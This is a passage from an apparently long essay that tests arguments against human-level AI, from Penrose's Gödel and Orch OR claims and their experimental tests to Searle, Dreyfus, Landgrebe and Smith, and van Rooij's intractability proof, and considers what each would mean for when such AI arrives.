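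Aaronson replied that arguments about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. People probably did evolve a general ability that they later applied to mathematics, but the argument gives no reason to think this ability isn't an algorithm, which is its most important step. Language models first learned some mathematics while being trained to predict ordinary text, which shows that a program can acquire mathematical skill without being designed for it.

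Kirkpatrick (2025) revives the mathematical claim in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*. Kirkpatrick argues that the theory of computation was designed from the start to be narrower than human thought, that mathematicians prove theorems outside the logic of artificial computers, and that devices would need a new kind of computing to replicate people.

Mathematicians do prove theorems that some formal systems can't. One of Penrose's favourite examples is a theorem that the English logician Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944. To build a Goodstein sequence, you write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. You then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. If you start from 3, you reach zero in five steps. If you start from 4, the numbers become enormous, and the number of steps has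 more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches zero. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

But set theory can prove Goodstein's theorem, and a computer can check the proof, so the theorem is beyond one formal system, not beyond computers. To support the claim that human thought has a non-computable ingredient, Kirkpatrick would need a method of proof that people can use reliably but no program could carry out under any axioms. Kirkpatrick also argues that neurons do more complex things than transistors. This may well be true, but programs routinely simulate things far more complex than a transistor, so it doesn't show that a program couldn't simulate a neuron.

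### Whether human-level AI would need this ability

Suppose Lucas was right that for every machine there is a Gödel sentence that people can recognise as true and the machine can't. To use this ability against a machine that matched their own reasoning, people would need to have a complete description of the formal system behind it and know that the system was consistent, which no job requires. For the systems that mathematicians work with, such as Peano arithmetic, a machine can prove the Gödel sentence by using stronger axioms.

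Lucas accepted that the question on which machines fail is "niggling". He also thought engineers might one day build machines that reproduced any particular piece of human mental behaviour and outperformed people in nearly all respects. He denied only that a single machine could do everything a mind can do. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive tasks would count as human-level, so human-level AI could arrive in 2035 even if Lucas was right.

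Penrose thinks that all conscious understanding is non-computable and that mathematics is only the clearest case. If he is right, computers should fail at any ordinary work that depends on understanding, so each such task that an AI system masters is evidence against him. His view also requires a physical process in the brain that no computer could simulate. None is known, so he proposes that physicists will have to revise quantum theory to find one.

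## Testing the proposal that the brain uses non-computable quantum physics

Even if an argument from Gödel's theorem succeeded, it would not explain how a brain does what no computer can. Computers can approximate all the established laws of physics, so Penrose needs a physical process not covered by those laws.

Penrose looks for a non-computable process in a gap in quantum theory. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states or places, and Schrödinger's equation determines exactly how the superposition develops. But anyone who measures the particle finds it in only one of these, and the theory gives only the probability of each result. Physicists call this change the collapse of the wavefunction, and they disagree about what happens during it. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) argues that collapse is the only serious place to look for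 a non-computable process that could matter in a brain.

### Orchestrated objective reduction

In the mid-1990s Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, proposed a theory of how the brain might use such a process. They called it orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. "Reduction" is another word for collapse, and "objective" means that it happens without an observer. The theory has five steps:

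1. Neurons contain microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide that help cells keep their shape. They consist of a protein called tubulin, and each neuron has about a billion tubulin molecules.
2. A tubulin can be in either of two states or in a superposition of both. Many tubulins in superposition together carry out a quantum computation.
3. The two states put the tubulin's mass in slightly different places. Mass curves space and time, so the superposition combines two different curvatures. Penrose thinks this is unstable and that gravity makes it collapse.
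4. The collapse selects one of the possible states. If the tubulins are well enough isolated from their surroundings, a non-computable influence guides the selection.
5. The selected states affect when neurons fire, and the collapse itself is a moment of consciousness.

The average time before collapse is

τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. When the arrangements differ only in position, E is the energy it would take to pull one away from the other against gravity. More mass makes the collapse faster. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a cat would collapse almost instantly. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give half a second for a billion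 tubulins. Since E grows in proportion to the number of tubulins, 20 billion would collapse in 25 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the 40 conscious moments a second that Hameroff and Penrose suggest.

New Scientist (2024) describes the theory as a series of independent proposals. At least five claims can fail separately:

| Claim | What follows if only this claim is false |
|---|---|
| Useful quantum states survive in the brain | Microtubules have only ordinary chemistry to work with |
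| These states affect thought | They are a by-product, like the heat from a computer chip |
| Gravity causes the collapse | The brain may still be a quantum computer, but the theory has lost its source of non-computability |
| The outcome is non-computable | A computer could in principle simulate the whole process |
| Human abilities depend on that outcome | Computers could do people's work without it |

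### Why quantum effects are not enough

A conventional computer can simulate ordinary quantum physics, though slowly. Signs of quantum effects in the brain therefore don't by themselves support Penrose's view of computers, although people often treat them as if they did. To simulate a superposition of n two-state units, a program stores one number for each possible combination of states, or 2ⁿ numbers in all, and updates them using Schrödinger's equation. Ten units need 1,024 numbers, and fifty need about 10¹⁵, which strains the largest supercomputers. For a billion tubulins, the count would have about 300 million digits.

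No conventional computer will ever run that last simulation, so a brain that relied on such states might have an ingredient that is infeasible to simulate on conventional computers, though still computable. A large enough quantum computer could run the simulation without storing all those numbers.

If collapse is random, a program can use a random number generator to choose outcomes with the right probabilities, and its behaviour would then follow the same statistics as the brain's. Penrose's proposal therefore requires outcomes to be selected by a rule that no program can reproduce.

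### How long quantum states could last in the brain

Quantum computers usually need extreme cold and careful isolation, but a brain is warm and wet. When a passing molecule bounces off a particle in superposition, the molecule carries away information about the particle's position. The superposition then involves the surroundings too, and the particle alone no longer behaves like a quantum system. Physicists call this decoherence.

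The theory is especially sensitive to interactions between a superposition and its surroundings. Hameroff and Penrose accept that if the two get mixed up, mass moving in the surroundings can trigger an early collapse. The surroundings would also add randomness, which would completely mask any non-computable influence on the result.

The physicist Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would happen. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all of those ions would be both inside and outside the cell, and a collision with any one of them would give the difference away. A single ion would keep its superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so a million of them would keep it for about 10⁻²⁰. For microtubules, he considered an electrical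 disturbance that travels along the tube and supposed that it was in two places at once. Leaving out the constants, his formula was

τ ∝ a³√(mT) / (N × s)

where a is the distance to the nearest ion outside, m is that ion's mass, T is the temperature, N is the amount of charge in superposition and s is the distance between the two positions. The result was 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten billion times as long.

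In a 2002 reply, Hagan and colleagues agreed that neurons can't be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but said that Orch OR doesn't require it. They also objected that Tegmark had tested the wrong model of microtubules. He had set s at 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, while in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in a tubulin move only about the width of a nucleus, which is about ten million times less. After this and other corrections to the electrical forces, they calculated a time between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They then supposed that a gel of protein and ordered water shields bundles of microtubules, keeping outside ions ten times further away. Since a is cubed in the formula, this multiplies the time by a thousand, to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second.

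The correction to s is fair if Tegmark's target was Orch OR. But the longest decoherence times depend on shielding that Hagan and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Their calculation also uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, while Orch OR requires a billion or more in superposition together, and larger superpositions usually decohere faster. They also point out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter times at lower temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. That is a reason to distrust the formula, but it isn't evidence that the decoherence time at body temperature is long.

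Other calculations differ just as widely. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for one kind of interaction between a microtubule and its surroundings and 10⁻¹⁶ for another. The review *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) supports Tegmark's conclusion. The estimates for microtubules range over about fifteen powers of ten, depending on what the modeller assumes is in superposition. Another calculation is therefore unlikely to settle the matter. A measurement could, but no one has yet reported a generally accepted measurement of a microtubule superposition lasting milliseconds in a living neuron.

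Tegmark's second argument applies even if some part of the brain can keep a superposition for a long time. To affect thought, that part must interact with neurons. Neurons decohere constantly, so the interaction would destroy the superposition. Hagan and colleagues answer that the microtubules could alternate between isolation and communication. The gel would form while they compute, then turn liquid so that the result can get out. This is possible in principle, but it adds another mechanism that someone has to find.

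### Microtubules and anaesthetics

One prediction of Orch OR is easier to test in a laboratory. Anaesthetics remove consciousness, so if consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics should disturb those states.

Researchers have looked for quantum effects in microtubules outside the body. When light excites certain parts of a tubulin, the energy can pass to neighbouring parts. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes measurements in which this energy travelled 6.6 nanometres on average. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate in the solution, and to 5.8 with isoflurane. In a 2024 study, Babcock and colleagues found superradiance in microtubules at room temperature, in which groups of molecules emitted light together, faster than they would have separately.

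These results are evidence that microtubules have quantum effects in warm conditions and that anaesthetics can weaken at least one of them. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin, about 8 nanometres, and this kind of light emission ends within nanoseconds. The theory needs a single superposition that spans a billion tubulins and lasts at least a million times longer.

The best-known animal experiment is by Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a drug that binds to microtubules and stabilises them. If the anaesthetic isoflurane works by acting on microtubules, epothilone B might interfere with its effect. In each session the researchers put a rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane and timed how long it took to lose its righting reflex. They tested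 the reflex by turning the rat on its back and waiting 30 seconds to see whether it got up. The people doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug. Each rat had three to six sessions before the drug and eight to eleven after it.

After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight took longer. If the drug had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than two of every thousand such experiments (p = 0.0016).

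The experiment's weakness is that the drug sessions always came after the control sessions, so the rats might simply have built up a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues cautiously estimated that tolerance could account for 40 of the 69 seconds. But when they left out eight outlying results, the confidence interval for the whole effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance could explain most or all of it. Four other rats that never received the drug were also 69 seconds slower by the end of about 70 days of sessions. Their series was longer than the main one, so this doesn't prove that tolerance caused the result. Undrugged rats tested on the same schedule would have been a much better control.

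Later work supports the finding. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that another team broadly replicated it, and *Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat study, cites a confirmation in mice. The evidence from people is weaker. Surgical patients who had taken similar drugs for cancer needed more painkillers, but not significantly more anaesthetic.

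Even if the drug does delay unconsciousness, the explanation may not involve quantum computation. Microtubules also transport materials inside neurons, so an anaesthetic that disrupted them could reduce ordinary signalling. Khan and colleagues accept that such explanations could fit their results. Isoflurane also acts on other targets, including receptors that inhibit neurons.

A stronger test would compare many anaesthetics. If they work by damping quantum effects, the more potent ones should damp them more. *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that so far only computer models have shown this pattern. Khan and colleagues also cite a mouse experiment with different isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas. The isotopes whose nuclei have spin were less effective, even though this quantum property normally makes no difference to chemistry. This is more direct evidence of a quantum effect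 on consciousness than the rat study, but it isn't evidence that the effect is non-computable, because a program can simulate spin.

### Underground tests of gravitational collapse

Physicists can test whether gravity causes collapse without studying the brain. A direct test would put a fairly heavy object in a superposition and see whether it collapses when the theory predicts it should. Hameroff and Penrose suggest using a crystal cube a hundredth of a millimetre wide, held for seconds or minutes in two places about the width of a nucleus apart. Nobody has done this yet. Experimenters have put atoms in two places half a metre apart, but atoms are far too light for this test.

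In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked instead for radiation, a predicted side effect of collapse. The physicist Lajos Diósi had arrived at the same formula for the collapse time before Penrose and built a full model around it. In this model, collapses happen at random, and each gives particles a small kick that makes charged particles emit radiation.

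The amount of radiation the theory predicts depends on a length, R₀, over which it spreads each particle's mass. Without some spreading, the gravitational energy would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. Penrose proposed setting R₀ to the natural spread in a nucleus's position, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the experiment's cold germanium crystal. The radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so halving R₀ makes the radiation eight times as strong.

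The detector ran for about 62 days under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays. It recorded 576 events, compared with 506 expected from known radioactivity. If R₀ had Penrose's value, collapses would have added about 140,000 events. The experimenters concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, eleven times his value.

Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reported a follow-up analysis that called Orch OR "highly implausible" in its simplest form. In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), some of the original experimenters, including Diósi, explain that the experiment ruled out only Diósi's random model combined with Penrose's value for R₀. It did not test Penrose's formula for the collapse time, because Penrose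 never specified how collapse unfolds and his argument alone predicts no radiation. Newer results from XENONnT, a dark-matter detector, raise the minimum R₀ in Diósi's model to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about 90 times Penrose's figure for germanium, but they don't test Penrose's formula either.

Penrose can therefore keep his formula by rejecting Diósi's model, but he then needs another account of collapse that produces little or no radiation. Spreading out the mass also creates a problem for the reply to Tegmark. Hagan and colleagues calculated the half-second collapse time by treating each nucleus as a compact ball that moves only about its own width. If its mass is instead spread over 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, as Penrose proposed, the spread is thousands of times larger than the movement. The two arrangements of mass then almost coincide, E becomes tiny, and on a rough calculation the collapse takes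 billions of times longer. Larger movements would speed it up, but they would also bring back the fast decoherence that Tegmark calculated.

### Whether any experiment bears on non-computability

The decoherence calculations are about whether quantum states survive, the anaesthetic experiments are about whether microtubules and quantum effects matter to consciousness, and the underground tests are about gravity. None of them tests whether the outcome of a collapse is non-computable. Even if all the results had supported Penrose, the brain could still be a quantum system with random collapses, which a computer can simulate.

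The theory specifies little about this step. Hameroff and Penrose treat the exact moment of each collapse as random, much like radioactive decay. They suggest that a non-computable influence affects the choice of outcome, but they give no equation for it, so experimenters have nothing definite to look for.

An experimenter could still check whether collapses in a very well isolated system depart from the probabilities of standard quantum theory, or follow a pattern where that theory predicts none. If they did neither, a random number generator could replace them. Either result would be a major discovery, but it would not establish non-computability, since a program can match any finite list of results. Physicists would also need a well-tested new law that mathematically implied non-computable outcomes. Penrose's reason for expecting such a law is still his argument from Gödel's theorem. Without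 that argument, evidence for quantum effects in the brain does not support the claim that computers can't match the brain.

### What each possibility would mean for the date

Microtubules might process information without using any long-lived quantum states. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that the microtubules in each neuron could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is the usual estimate for the whole brain. With about 10¹¹ neurons, the total would be 10²⁷, so a machine that had to match all of it would need 10¹¹ times as much computing power as the usual estimate. That would add about 11 years at the recent 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute, or about 28 years at the 2.5-fold rate in Cotra's forecast. The delay would last centuries only if growth nearly stopped.

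If the brain is a quantum computer whose collapses are random, copying it on conventional hardware could be infeasible. But engineers would have to wait for large, reliable quantum computers only if the tasks they want AI to do need quantum computation. AI systems already write programs and solve research-level mathematics problems on conventional chips, so any need for quantum hardware would have to come from other tasks.

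If the brain uses a non-computable process, neither conventional nor quantum computers could do work that needs that process, but other kinds of machines might. Hameroff and Penrose describe each collapse as a purely physical process. If an organ that uses it evolved, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too, by isolating the right material and letting its collapses control the output. They would first need to find the new physical law and then learn to shield the device from its surroundings. We have no good basis for estimating how long that would take, and it could well take centuries.

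## Testing the arguments that thought cannot be modelled or learned by a program

Several well-known arguments against human-level AI don't rely on Gödel's theorem or new physics. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that nobody can write human skill down as rules. More recent critics claim that the brain is too complex to model, that only living things can tell what is relevant, or that a machine could not learn human behaviour from data in any realistic time. Some of these arguments, if right, would be reasons to expect human-level AI later, but Searle's would not.

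### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rule book to match their shapes to other shapes, which he passes out. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what the questions or answers mean.

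Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs manipulate symbols according to their shape.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shape is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The room is meant to make step 3 convincing. The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and that the man, the book and the symbols together understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. His critics respond that his head would then contain a second mind. Someone who asked it in Chinese where it grew up might get a different answer from the one Searle would give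 in English. The two sides disagree about whether this second mind would exist, and the thought experiment can't settle that.

The picture of a man with a book also makes the task look smaller than it is. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A man doing one operation a second without a break would need about 11,000 years to produce a single short word. Our intuitions about what such a system would understand are probably worthless. This weakens the support for step 3 but doesn't refute it, because Searle's conclusion is about programs running at any speed.

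Searle was attacking the claim that the right program would literally have a mind. Whether he is right doesn't affect the date of human-level AI, which depends only on performance. He supposes from the start that the program answers as well as a native speaker. If its lack of understanding made it worse at some task, the people outside the room could notice, and it would no longer be the program he described.

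### Dreyfus on bodies and know-how

Dreyfus's argument is about what machines can do, so it could affect the date. He began it in his 1965 RAND paper and developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at that time mostly wrote programs as explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that this could never produce human-level skill:

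1. Most skill is know-how, and people can't state it as rules. A cyclist stays upright without knowing the physics of balance.
2. Every rule about everyday life has exceptions. People usually stand about an arm's length from a stranger they are talking to, but not in a crowded lift or a noisy bar. A program would need further rules to tell it when the first rule applies, and more rules for those, without end.
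3. People avoid this regress because they are always already in a situation. They have a body, needs and an upbringing, so what matters usually stands out to them without a search through all the facts.
4. A computer has none of these, so programmers would have to supply everything as explicit facts, which they can't do.

Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of written rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. After decades of work and millions of entries, it still had nothing close to an ordinary person's common sense.

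Today's systems learn from examples. The computer follows exact rules when it does the arithmetic, but nobody writes rules for holding a conversation. The system learns that skill through training, and the skill is as hard to put into words as knowing how to ride a bicycle. The regress in step 2 does not arise, because programmers don't try to list the exceptions.

Dreyfus saw this difference. In a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, an engineer, he accepted that neural networks could learn skills without rules, but he now questioned whether they would generalise as people do. Any set of examples fits many patterns, so a network will generalise from examples as a person would only if it treats the same things as similar. The brothers thought this would require human needs and emotions and a body like ours.

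Language models are evidence against the revised objection. They have no bodies, but given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, they usually continue as a person would. One explanation is that they learned from text written by people with bodies, and this text contains much of what Dreyfus thought only a body could provide. For example, any large model can explain why it is acceptable to stand close to a stranger in a lift.

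Human cases also suggest that thought needs less of a body than Dreyfus supposed. Lenat pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands, even to read Braille, but she was eloquent and had learned a great deal from being read to. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body with a front and a back, which she could move through the world. That is true, but if so little of a body is enough, it is hard to say which cognitive tasks a machine without one would fail.

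His objection holds up better for physical skills, where robots are still far behind people, and perhaps for learning a particular job over months. In both cases the missing ingredient would be something not yet discovered. If a machine had to grow up in a body among people, much like the child machine Turing proposed educating in 1950, raising one at human speed would take about 20 years. Engineers could then copy it as often as they liked. They would need good enough robots first, but the delay would still be decades rather than centuries.

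### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have an argument that applies to machines that learn as well as to those that follow written rules. Their book is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticises it in detail. In slightly shortened form, he finds this reasoning in it:

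1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. It is mathematically impossible to make such a model of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's next step depends on much more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging its behaviour over time or space loses information. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human conversation is like this, so no sample of past conversations could be adequate training data for future ones. They add that even an approximate model would fail, because its errors would grow exponentially. One of their examples is turbulence, which nobody can calculate exactly, even though they count it among the simplest complex systems.

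Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith claim far more in step 3 than they show. They compare their result to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, but they offer no such proof. Their evidence is that the kinds of mathematics known today don't work. To rule out new kinds, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg and say that the discovery would have to be more far-reaching than calculus. Rapaport points out that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems, which Landgrebe and Smith rely on, as saying that such systems are algorithmic and that it is wrong to call them incomprehensible.

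Step 2 is even less secure. A machine can match a person's results without copying the process behind them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still don't understand feathers. The results needn't be perfect either, because human ability covers a wide range and a machine only has to fall within it. Landgrebe and Smith want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard no human driver meets. They expect a machine with an inadequate model of language to miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, but people sometimes do these things too.

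Errors that grow exponentially need not matter. Weather forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow too fast, but their programs can still generate a month of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine that works as a lawyer has to say something a good lawyer might say. It doesn't have to predict what a particular lawyer would say, which even another good lawyer couldn't do.

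Rapaport accepts part of the case. In 2023 he thought neural networks trained on statistics would not be enough for AGI, and wanted to combine them with programs for reasoning and common sense. If he is right, present systems lack an ingredient that researchers either have not discovered or know about but have not yet added.

If Landgrebe and Smith were right about both steps, human-level AI would require a discovery greater than calculus, and a forecast of centuries would be reasonable. If step 2 is false, no such discovery is necessary. Their predictions about language have also fared badly. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data a network would need to respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and though they make mistakes, they make far fewer than one would expect if nobody could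 gather adequate data.

### Whether only living things can tell what is relevant

Another answer to Dreyfus's question of how people notice what matters comes from biology. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every organism has this ability and that no algorithm can fully capture it.

They contrast the "small world" in which a program works with the "large world" in which an organism lives. In a small world, the program's designers have fixed in advance what can exist, and every problem is clearly defined. A large world contains an unlimited number of things that might matter and few clear signals, so an organism has to pick out what is relevant before it can reason about a problem.

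What is relevant depends on the organism as well as on its surroundings. Water is like thick syrup to a single-celled paramecium and a thin fluid to a porpoise, so the two face different problems in it. Relevance also depends on goals, and Jaeger and colleagues think that only living things have goals of their own, because only they have to keep rebuilding themselves to avoid dying. An algorithm has no goals of its own, so in their view it never faces the problem of relevance. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that this process can't be an algorithm, and that thought, which depends on it, is not fundamentally computation.

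A short program can simulate how the numbers of foxes and rabbits affect each other, so mutual influence alone doesn't put a process beyond computers. Jaeger and colleagues therefore need the stronger claim that new possibilities keep appearing that no description could have included in advance. This would be a serious problem for a program that worked from a fixed list of relevant features, but a learning system doesn't have such a list. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to find out for itself which features of the ARC-AGI-3 games mattered.

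Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the game designers had fixed the grid and the keys beforehand. But a person's eyes and ears also limit what can reach the mind. They also say that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules have coded for, "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test, since a critic can call almost any success implicit in the rules afterwards.

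The larger difficulty is that a machine without goals might still be able to do the work. A lawyer can tell which facts matter to a client's case without wanting what the client wants, and a machine might do the same for its employer. Jaeger and colleagues separate the claim that a process is computation from the claim that a computer can approximate it, and human-level AI needs only a good enough approximation. They also attribute the ability to tell what matters to bacteria. If they are right, machines that write programs and prove theorems lack something that every bacterium has, so much cognitive work evidently doesn't require it.

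If some other cognitive work did require it, the missing ingredient would be non-computable. Engineers would then have to build something close to a living thing, and nobody has a sound way to estimate when they could do that.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer something the other critics don't, a mathematical proof. They grant that thought is computation, so some program must behave as people do. Their claim is that nobody could find it by learning from data, because the time or the data required would be astronomical. In other words, they argue for an infeasible ingredient. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

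In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program A that fits in her computer's memory and behaves acceptably in new situations.

The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the ones that a person might show in situation s. A program that picked at random would be right with probability |Bₛ|/|B|. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better:

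probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the situation written as a string of 0s and 1s, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human, a program choosing at random would pick a human one 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², a program would pass if it did so 5.0001% of the time. Ingenia's method needs only a small chance of finding such a program, and that chance may also shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n.

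The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples that each consist of a string x and a single bit y. You are guaranteed that either some efficient program below a given size always predicts y correctly from x, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. This means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists have failed to solve quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

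van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast way to do Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method M.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M as if each x were a situation and each y were what a person did.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing that M finds can beat chance by a noticeable amount. The test result therefore shows which case is true.
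5. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If that is impossible, M can't exist.

"Quickly" has a precise meaning here. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The steps of an intractable method outgrow every such power. The proof gives no exact rate, but 2ⁿ is a typical example:

| Length of the situation, n | Steps if they grow as n² | Steps if they grow as 2ⁿ |
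|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 100 bits | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 800 bits (a sentence of 100 characters) | 640,000 | about 10²⁴¹ |

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for the second row of the last column and would never finish the third. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore think that success in simple situations is no evidence of success in realistic ones. They call present AI systems "decoys", which look human until somebody tests them rigorously.

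### Whether the proof is about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in step 2. Ingenia's method has to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on those examples. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a small, efficient program could follow. Computer scientists have accepted something close to this since the 1980s.

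Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet". Every step still holds, so the proof now concludes that no machine can learn to label those photographs, but AlexNet learned to do it in 2012. A similar substitution would lead to the equally false conclusion that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Machines succeed at these tasks because the data have structure. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to belong to the same object, and AlexNet's design took advantage of this. Human behaviour has structure too. People nearly always follow the rules of chess when they play and the rules of grammar when they speak. To prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, someone would have to describe this structure mathematically and show that it doesn't make the behaviour learnable, and nobody has done either.

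This also undermines the claim that the result is a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made Ingenia's problem easier in several ways, with perfect data and a very low standard, but they made it harder by requiring her method to work on any data at all.

Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has defended the proof by suggesting it is important that the proof uses only data a fast program could generate, rather than completely arbitrary data. Guerzhoy answers that this still includes a great deal that people would never produce, such as the output of a cipher designed to have no visible pattern. People can carry out any procedure, including a cipher, with pen and paper, as a defender could point out, but they then write down the intermediate steps, and a machine that saw those steps might learn the procedure easily. If someone hid the steps and the secret key,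 neither a machine nor a person could predict the output.

In a 2026 article on psychology and AI, van Rooij and her co-authors again treat the result as established and say that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

They say that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, which is only to beat chance. For written conversation this is very hard to believe. Almost every random string of characters is gibberish, so the chance of producing a sensible reply at random is practically zero, while language models give sensible replies most of the time. Careful tests may still reveal differences between these models and people, but the proof doesn't require models to match people. The theorem is about what happens as the length of a text grows without limit, so success at any particular length can't refute it, but it also can't show that machines will fail with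 texts of the length people use.

### Why children can learn

Children learn human behaviour from examples, and from far fewer words than a language model needs. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that thought is computation, and their theorem covers every possible learning method. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to the method a child's brain uses, and learning that behaviour would be intractable for children too.

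Children probably don't start from nothing, because evolution has prepared them to learn from other people. But the theorem sets no limit on what a learning method may have built in. What a child is born with helps because it suits human behaviour. It would be useless for arbitrary data, which is Guerzhoy's point. Developers can also build helpful assumptions into a machine, if they can find them.

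Evolution found the right assumptions, which counts against a defender who then says that finding them is the intractable part. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who thinks the physical world can't produce language users in a feasible number of steps must either give up the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution or accept that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks the first is easier to believe. Shulman and Bostrom raised the second possibility about evolution.

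Guerzhoy leaves out a third possibility, that evolution may have solved a problem that is intractable in general but manageable at the size people need. Intractability describes how fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size, and people only face situations of limited size. Machines would not have to solve larger cases either.

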